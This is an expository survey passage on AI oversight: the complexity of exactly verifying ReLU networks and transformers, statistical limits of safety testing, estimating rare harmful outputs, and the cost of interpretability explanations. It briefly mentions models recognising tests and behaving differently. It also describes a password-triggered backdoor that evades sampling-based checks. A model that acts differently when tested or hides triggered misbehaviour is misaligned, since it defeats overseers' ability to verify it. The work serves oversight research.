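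Soltanalian's numerical checks illustrate why the gap must grow. Soltanalian combines copies of the eight-clause network into larger networks and measures how much noise the proof's bound can tolerate. If every copy contains the unsatisfiable formula, the tolerable noise stays near 0.0011 from one copy to 128. If only one copy does, it falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085. The checks also test noise far above the theorem's level. At 0.042, larger networks still keep the right answer more reliably than small ones, but at 0.063 the noise shifts the maximum in one direction, and adding copies no longer makes the answer reliable.

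Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict how long verification takes on networks trained from real data, because the noise is random but an adversary still chooses the underlying network. It also does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs, few units that can switch on or off within the box, or margins that training happens to create.

### Few inputs, few layers

In the 3-SAT reduction, the number of inputs grows with the formula, so a network with few inputs might still be easy to check. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, a simple method runs in polynomial time. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three), and these boundaries cut the input space into regions. Within each region, every first-layer unit stays on or stays off, so the next layer adds its own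 flat boundaries. After the last hidden layer, the network is linear on each region, and a linear program quickly finds the maximum there.

With n units per hidden layer, d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer), Froese and colleagues bound the running time by n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. For two layers, 100 units and 10 inputs, the first factor is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. Such a network has at most about 2 × 10¹³ regions, but a computer that solved a million linear programs per second would still need more than seven months to go through that many. With only two inputs, it would have at most 5,051 regions.

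The check is slow mainly because the number of input variables, d, is in the exponent of the running time. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if an algorithm can solve it in f(d) · N^c steps, where N is the size of the problem's description, f is any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. One example is checking whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives the same output for two different inputs, which has a running time of (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in N.

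Clique appears to be a problem of the other kind. It asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. W[1] is the class of problems that can be translated into Clique with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one, and FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that Clique has no f(k) · N^c algorithm. The higher classes W[2], W[3] and so on include problems that seem harder still.

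Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever gives a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, d. So unless FPT = W[1], no exact verifier runs in f(d) · N^c steps even for two-layer networks, where N is the size of the network, f is any computable function and c is a constant.

The proof starts from a version of Clique in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input selects a vertex of that colour. The vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 form a Sidon set, but 1, 2 and 3 do not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies the pair of vertices, so a single hidden layer can raise the output for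 pairs that share an edge. The maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three colours, the maximum is 6 with a clique and at most 5 without one.

ETH implies that no algorithm solves Clique in f(k) · n^(o(k)) steps, where o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k. Because d equals k, the same lower bound applies to verification, with d in the exponent. Froese and colleagues concluded that enumerating regions is essentially optimal for a fixed number of layers. This is much stronger than W[1]-hardness, which does not rule out an exponent such as √d, which would be 10 instead of 100 for a network with 100 inputs.

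A deep network can be hard to check even if it has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether a deep ReLU network ever outputs 0 is NP-complete when the network has a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reaches a similar result by unrolling the steps of a time-limited Turing machine into the layers of a network of width four. If such a network instead runs repeatedly on its own output, with no limit on the number of rounds, it can carry out any computation. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can then decide for every such network whether it will eventually stop.

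### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both results have formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

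The new running time is 2 to the power of n · log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent and a polynomial factor outside it. This is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. However, if the constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent would drop below n/2 only for formulas with more than 2²⁵⁶ variables.

The refutation doesn't produce a faster verifier either. The reduction turns formulas into networks, but a faster verifier would have to translate networks into formulas while adding few variables. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Encoding a network's arithmetic bit by bit also adds too many variables.

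There is no longer a proof that enumeration is essentially optimal. The theorem that verification needs about n^d steps if ETH holds is still correct, but it no longer establishes a lower bound because ETH is false. The same is true of the corresponding theorems on Lipschitz constants and on networks with few inputs and many layers. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. Nobody has found an algorithm that beats the old bound for verification, and as of early December 2026 no paper appears to have re-derived or overturned it.

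Several other hypotheses are good candidates to replace ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, identifies which related hypotheses failed along with ETH and which did not. FPT ≠ W[1] is still a viable assumption, but it has lost some support because it can no longer be derived from ETH. The k×k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed four days after OpenAI's announcement, is a stronger assumption that also remains viable. It states that no algorithm can take a graph whose vertices form a k-by-k grid and find a clique with one vertex from each row in 2^(o(k log k)) steps. Trying every combination takes k^k steps, which is 2^(k log k).

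Szeider showed that this hypothesis again rules out f(k) · n^(o(k)) algorithms for Clique. For its two-layer bound, the reduction by Froese and colleagues uses ETH only to rule out such algorithms, so enumeration is again essentially optimal for two-layer networks under the new hypothesis. The hypothesis is only weeks old, and few people have tried to disprove it. A faster Clique algorithm that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published in November does not refute it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, that algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent on the grid version.

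Brunner and colleagues return to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are far from refuting SH, because they save less than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues prove that the bound carries over to any problem that 3-SAT can be reduced to with only a constant-factor increase in size. Soltanalian's reduction meets this condition, with four units per clause. So if SH is true, no exact verifier can handle every one-hidden-layer network with s units in 2^(s^0.99) steps.

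| What no exact verifier can do for every network | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Finish in expected polynomial time after slight random noise on the weights | NP not in BPP | Open, widely believed |
| Finish in f(d) · N^c steps on two-layer networks | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, no longer backed by ETH |
| Finish in f(d) · N^(o(d)) steps on two-layer networks | ETH | Refuted; the k×k Clique Hypothesis would restore the bound |
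| Finish in 2^(s^0.99) steps on networks with s units | SH | Open |

Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof by a human or a machine. One of Fortnow's readers objected that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, which is a fair point after the autumn of 2026. Fortnow also notes that even if P ≠ NP were proved, programs could still work well on the instances people care about.

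### Uncertain weights, transformers and circuits

Some variants of the problem are harder than NP. An overseer may want a guarantee that holds for every setting of the weights within a small tolerance, for example because the hardware rounds them unpredictably. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this makes verification complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that can be restated as asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE. The result holds for arbitrarily tight tolerances, and even for networks without any ReLU units. Such a network is a linear function when its weights are fixed, so a linear program can check it quickly, but when the weights can vary, the output contains products of unknown weights from different layers. The result does not apply to Soltanalian's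 noise, because there the verifier sees the weights after the noise is applied and has to check only that one network.

Language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens and let each position use information from the others. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange asked whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a whole sequence at once, accepts any input at all. The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, where every number has a set number of bits, as on real hardware. Even then, it is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings, which means at least as hard as every problem whose yes answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time.

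That last bound needs no unproven assumption, because theorists have proved that NEXPTIME contains problems outside NP, and so outside P. But it does assume that input length has no practical limit. A deployed model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can read. If any input that fits in the window is short enough to write out in full, a bad input is a certificate that can be checked by running the model once. The question is then in NP again, although trying every input is still infeasible.

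A network that runs on fixed-width numbers with inputs of fixed size is in effect a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. Rice's theorem has no exact counterpart for circuits, because some non-trivial properties of what a circuit computes, such as "outputs 1 when every input bit is 0", can be checked with a single run. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan proved a similar result for counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They showed that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard, where UP is the part of NP in which each yes answer has exactly one certificate. Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe later extended this hardness result to problems whose yes answers have up to any constant number of certificates.

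Suppose a circuit outputs 1 whenever a system misbehaves. "Misbehaves on no input" and "misbehaves on at most 1,000 inputs" are then counting properties, and deciding any non-trivial counting property exactly is UP-hard. UP-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since UP could equal P even if NP does not. But a yes-or-no version of factoring is in UP, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. A fast procedure for deciding any one of these properties would therefore factor large numbers fast and break RSA encryption.

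### What verifiers manage in practice

Most practical tools avoid the exact problem, at least at first. An incomplete verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound on the network's output, which may be higher than the true maximum. If the bound is at most τ, the network is safe. Otherwise the verifier gives no answer.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit could take. In the eight-clause network, every literal unit lies between 0 and 1/2 and the fourth unit of each clause is at least 0, so the limit is 1 per clause and 8 in total. The true maximum is 7/3, but a limit of 8 is too loose to prove that the output stays below τ = 5/2. The limit is so loose because the method allows every literal to be true at once, including both x₁ and "not x₁".

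Branching recovers some of the loss. If we split each input's range at 1/2, we get eight smaller boxes, and the same calculation gives a limit of 23/6, or about 3.8, in each. Tools that combine branching with linear programs eventually reach the exact answer, but splitting every input's range once produces 2^d boxes for a network with d inputs. Better limits reduce the number of splits needed, and Froese and colleagues list several techniques for obtaining them, including cutting planes and methods that bound many neurons jointly. Soltanalian notes that convex relaxations, which replace each ReLU by a simpler shape that encloses it, scale well but cannot become arbitrarily tight without branching or other extra structure. Some tools can also output a proof of safety for a separate program to check.

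The worst-case figures are a poor guide to how these tools perform on actual networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex mainly on ACAS Xu, a family of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The enumeration bound for such a network is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, yet Reluplex settled most of the properties they gave it.

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which ran for the sixth time in 2025. Soltanalian cites the competition's results as evidence of continuing progress and of large differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Its benchmarks have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

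The size of the box often matters more than the number of parameters. If the box allows only tiny changes to one image, most ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout it, and the verifier can treat them as linear. It has to split into cases only for the units that can switch. With 20 such units there are at most about a million cases, however large the rest of the network is, while 200 could give 10⁶⁰. Verifiers can therefore certify that small changes to a particular image won't alter a large classifier's answer, but still fail on a much smaller network when the box covers every input the network might receive.

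## What tests can certify when the code is not read

An exact verifier checks whether a property holds for every input in a defined set, but for a large language model that set would have to contain every prompt the model might receive. In practice, overseers mostly test such models by sending a sample of prompts and judging the replies. This requires only the ability to query the model and works on systems of any size, but it gives a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

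### Three billion tests for one in a billion

If a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and an overseer draws n test inputs independently from the same population, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. After n tests without a failure, the overseer therefore has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand passes with no failures give a bound of about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

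Engineers of flight-control software faced this problem decades ago, because life-critical systems typically had to have a failure probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to confirm such a figure by running the software and counting failures. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years. Keeping the risk of a wrong verdict reasonably low requires waiting for three failures, which raises the expected wait to 342 years.

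Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). An even chance of surviving the next billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior belief can replace some of the testing, but in their example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must believe in roughly that median before the test begins.

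A developer's track record doesn't supply a prior that strong either. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. Taking a vote among several independently written programs has limited benefit, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

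Language models are easier to test than autopilots in one respect, because a developer can run many short conversations in parallel, whereas a flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second in real time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that users already send language models billions of queries a day. Three billion test prompts would therefore be expensive but possible. But if each test is a full day's work by an agent, three billion tests take about eight million years of running time, divided among the copies the developer can afford to run.

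Someone also has to judge the results. Over three billion replies, an automatic grader with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms, and each alarm would need a closer look. If the grader misses half of the real failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Whether the tests resemble use

The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The assumption is even harder to meet for AI systems because users find new applications, attackers search for prompts that work, and OpenAI reports that models have become better at recognising tests, which can change their behaviour during testing.

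Tests can be made more realistic by drawing them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes recent conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The method removes much of the mismatch between tests and use, although the users in these conversations were talking to the old model. It does not reduce the number of replies needed to rule out rare behaviour. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, it cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Ruling out even that rate would take 600,000 clean replies under the 3/n rule.

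### Agarwal's threshold example

A sampling bound always leaves some chance of error. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure could instead prove that a system is aligned. The main example, simple enough to check by hand, is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05.

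A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test input falls in that interval, the two systems give the same test results. A sound checker must then reject both, so it rejects an aligned system and is not complete.

Agarwal derives a minimum size for this failure. Any n test points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the widest gap is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Suppose the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable thresholds lies in the middle of that gap. All systems with thresholds inside the gap give the same answers to the n tests, so a sound checker must reject them all, including the acceptable ones below the boundary. These fill an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary at 0.05, the checker rejects every acceptable system.

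However, this argument places the boundary after the overseer has chosen the tests. An overseer who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can test x = 0.05. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so one test settles every case except θ = 0.05 itself. The argument also assumes that the overseer fixes all the test points in advance. An overseer who chooses each test based on earlier answers can halve the remaining interval each time and locate θ to within 1/512 after nine tests. Agarwal states the bound for any deterministic checker, but it fails for this adaptive one.

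These shortcuts work because the example has a single threshold on a line, so the overseer can use each answer to decide which way to look next. A program might instead misbehave only when given a secret password of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, and every wrong guess gets the same harmless reply, so choosing the tests adaptively doesn't help and the lower bound holds.

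In the threshold example, a checker with full access can read θ from the system's parameters and compare it with 0.05. This checker is sound, complete and fast, and it runs no tests. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, but the proof assumes that two systems with the same answers must get the same verdict. That is true only if the checker sees nothing except the answers, so the theorem applies only to checkers limited to queries.

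Agarwal combines this statistical theorem with a computational one, which draws on Rice's theorem and the hardness of network verification. Together they are meant to show that no checker can be sound, complete and fast (in polynomial time) at once. Any two of these are possible. Exact verifiers are sound and complete, incomplete verifiers can be sound and fast, and a checker that approves everything is complete and fast.

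For an overseer with full access, the trilemma depends entirely on the computational theorem, which for ordinary feedforward networks assumes that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a checker that could read the weights could verify any ReLU network over a box exactly in polynomial time. Agarwal holds that the statistical barrier would remain even then, but this is true only for checkers limited to queries.

Agarwal's experiment has the same problem. It applies interval bound propagation to a small trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which is required to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certifies regions covering up to 49% of the square, is inconclusive for those covering 64% or more, and guarantees only an output of at least 0.0002 over the whole square. It falls short because its bounds are loose. Agarwal attributes the gap to the statistical theorem, even though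 the method uses the network's weights. A network of this size has at most 529 linear regions, so an exact verifier could check them all and determine whether the network meets the requirement.

### What a pass shows about the examinee

An evaluator who runs enough tests still has to recognise a wrong answer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats the evaluator's ability to tell inputs apart as the limit. It describes this ability with a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups. The evaluator can tell two inputs apart only if they are in different groups. The system under test, called the examinee, has its own partition.

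Mahran's worked example has twenty inputs, but four are enough. Each input is a worked solution to a maths problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer of either 3 or 8. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has two groups. Mahran uses an "echo test", in which the judge sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from that input. Three examinees might reply as follows:

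| Input | Examinee that copies the input | Examinee that reads only the answer | Examinee that reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 (fails) |
| flawed, 8 | flawed, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 (fails) |

The copier and the answer-reader both pass, and the judge sees 3, 3, 8 and 8 from each. The judge can conclude that both can tell a 3 from an 8, but not that only the copier can also tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. The reasoning-reader fails even though it draws a distinction that the judge misses, so failing does not show that an examinee is less discerning overall.

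The general theorem is that an examinee that passes the echo test on every input draws at least the distinctions that the judge draws, but passing never rules out that it draws more. If the examinee could not tell apart two inputs that the judge can, it would have to give both the same reply. No reply is acceptable for both, so it would fail on one of them. Passing cannot rule out finer distinctions because an examinee that draws them can give replies that look the same to the judge as those of an examinee that does not. Mahran also proves that no other test the judge can grade reveals more about the examinee's distinctions than the echo test does.

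A better judge therefore helps, but harder questions graded by the same judge don't. In the example, a second judge that reads only the reasoning would separate valid solutions from flawed ones. Together, the two judges could tell all four inputs apart, so the answer-reader would fail. Having the first judge grade everything twice would not help.

The theorem assumes that the examinee has no memory between tests, so that the same input always gets the same reply. Mahran handles random sampling by counting the random seed as part of the input. If the judge cannot hold the seed fixed, an examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart has at most a 1/4 chance of passing on both by luck. Testing each input five times reduces this chance to at most about one in a thousand. The theorem covers an agent that keeps notes from one test to the next only if the overseer resets it between tests.

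Exhaustive testing is a more serious requirement, because the positive half holds only if the judge tries both members of every pair that the examinee might confuse. Mahran accepts that this is infeasible and does not estimate how many tests it would take to find such a pair. An overseer who tests only a sample of inputs can get only statistical bounds.

The positive half is also of little use for current language models, because a system that can copy its prompt word for word already draws every possible distinction in Mahran's sense, whether or not it understands any of them. Mahran states that distinguishing inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If two questions have different correct answers, a model must tell them apart to get both right, but it can do so and still get both wrong. This leaves the negative half, which matters most when a developer wants to argue from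 test results that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Estimating rare behaviour from the tail of a sample

The 3/n rule uses only whether each test passed or failed. But a language model usually samples its replies at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply on one attempt might get a harmful one if it is repeated a thousand times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most likely next token, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

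*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these hidden probabilities to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. It measures each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and tracks how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries n. Under fairly general conditions, the statistics of extreme values allow only three types of tail. For one of them, −ln p for the worst of n queries shrinks as a power of n. The forecast fits this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extends it to larger n.

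Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the top 0.1% have at least e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. Then −ln p halves from 20 to 10 between the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the worst in 100,000 about e⁻²·⁵, or 8%. A developer who saw no failures in a test of 1,000 queries could thus still predict a risk of failure in a deployment a hundred times larger.

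Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample.

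Most of these experiments used the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful text, and many providers do not reveal such probabilities. An overseer who can only query the model has to estimate each one by sampling replies. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 replies per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

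Extrapolation avoids the limit set by the 3/n rule by assuming more about the system. It assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, which is false if attackers adapt to the model. It also assumes that the sample reaches the part of the tail where the pattern holds. Because the fit uses only ten points, the result depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and expect the method to extend to billions of queries. Butler and Finelli rejected a similar step for flight software, arguing that a model that fits moderate failure rates may not fit extremely low ones, and that confirming the fit would require the tests the model was meant to replace.

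Later methods make rare events more common in the sample, then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues use a steering vector to create an unsafe version of the model and sample from it. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. The method measures probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. It requires access to the model's internal activity, and the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce. Rewording a request, even without any intent to attack, can also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is unreliable for another.

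*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, using only queries to the model. To study extremely long replies, for example, the method might find the prompts with the longest 10% of replies, then search similar prompts for those with the longest 10% of replies, and so on. If 20% of replies pass the final limit after two such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method produced estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

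Those probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and the figures vary considerably when they build the distribution from a different language model. The method also needs behaviour that comes in degrees, so that the search can move from prompts that produce somewhat long replies to prompts that produce very long ones. The program with the 20-letter password has no intermediate behaviour. Its elicitation probability is zero for every prompt without the password, so there is also no tail to extrapolate from.

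## Explaining a network: cost, uniqueness and length

A password that testers would never guess still leaves a trace in the weights, so an overseer with full access might find it by working out how the network operates. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this by translating a trained network into an algorithm that people can follow. To prove limits on it, theorists first need to define an explanation. Most define it as either a smaller object that reproduces the network's behaviour or a list of the inputs or internal parts responsible for that behaviour, with a stated accuracy in both cases. The definition has to take size into account, because otherwise a copy of the network would be a perfect explanation of it.

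### Finding the reasons for one decision

Suppose a lending network approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both a job and savings, and it approves an applicant who has all three. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies several questions that such an applicant or an auditor might ask.

One question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is two, the guarantor and either the job or the savings. Another is about sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision whatever the other features are. "Has a guarantor" is a sufficient reason, and so is "has a job and savings". Both are minimal, since neither contains a smaller sufficient reason, but only the first has the minimum size. An auditor might also ask how often the network approves people with a job.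 The other two features can take four combinations, and three of them lead to approval.

With three features, anyone can answer these questions by trying all eight combinations. With hundreds of features that is impossible, and the difficulty then depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
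| Do these particular features settle the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features settle it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many combinations of the unknown features lead to a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams in the table generalise decision trees. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. For example, one combination of the other features that reverses the decision is enough to refute a supposed sufficient reason. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would be in NP if programs could get instant answers to NP questions. Finding a small sufficient reason for a ReLU network is in Σ₂ᵖ because even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. #P is the class of problems where the task is to count the certificates.

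The easy cases have simple algorithms. A linear classifier adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the auditor adds features in order of how much they contribute to the verdict, and stops once the remaining features could not reverse it even at their least favourable values. For a decision tree, the auditor goes through every branch that ends in the opposite verdict and counts the features on it that differ from the applicant's. The branch with the fewest differences gives the smallest change that would reverse the verdict.

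In the last row, counting is as hard for a single weighted sum as for a deep network, which casts some doubt on the common view that linear models are interpretable. Interpretability depends partly on the reader, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right measure of it. Fast algorithms can answer most of these questions for a decision tree with a million branches, but nobody could read the tree.

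### Finding the parts responsible

A circuit is a part of a network that connects the network's inputs to its outputs. It is sufficient for a behaviour if it still produces that behaviour when the rest of the network is deleted. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treat a circuit as a set of neurons and study the problem of deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size. The problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on only one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input.

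This difference matters in practice because a fast translation can turn the one-input problem into a logic formula, and software for solving large formulas often works well on NP-complete problems. No such translation exists for the all-inputs problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class. Adolfi and colleagues also use the difference to explain why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset often fail outside it.

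Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either, because the problem is W[1]-hard even when depth is a parameter. These hardness results rely on P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], so they hold even if ETH is false.

A weaker kind of minimal circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. One way to find such a circuit is to put the neurons in any order and delete them from the front. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone once every neuron is deleted, so at some point deleting one more neuron breaks it. Repeated halving finds such a point in a network of a million neurons with about 20 runs. But the circuit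 may still contain 900,000 neurons, nearly all of them irrelevant.

Deleting neurons one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in place. Suppose that one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting either changes the output, but deleting both does not, so the search keeps both. A well-known algorithm by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are useful but often larger than necessary. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. More recent work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

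Some other useful searches are also fast. A researcher can find neurons that respond to a concept by running the network on examples with and without the concept, then listing the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on every example with it and on none without it. Checking whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of 20 suspect neurons takes at most about a million runs, whatever the size of the network.

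### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with unlimited computing power, the search may return too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logic gate to every neuron so that the gate's value matches the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

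Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested candidate neurons by overwriting them with the values they take on a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. For two XOR algorithms, they found a total of 159 ways to match the steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

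The two algorithms give incompatible accounts of what happens inside the network. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then outputs true only if both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs true if either is true. When exactly one input is on, the first algorithm's intermediate values are the same whichever input it is, while the second's depend on which one it is. This difference doesn't matter for predicting the output, but it would matter a lot to an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring network retains an applicant's sex after its first few layers.

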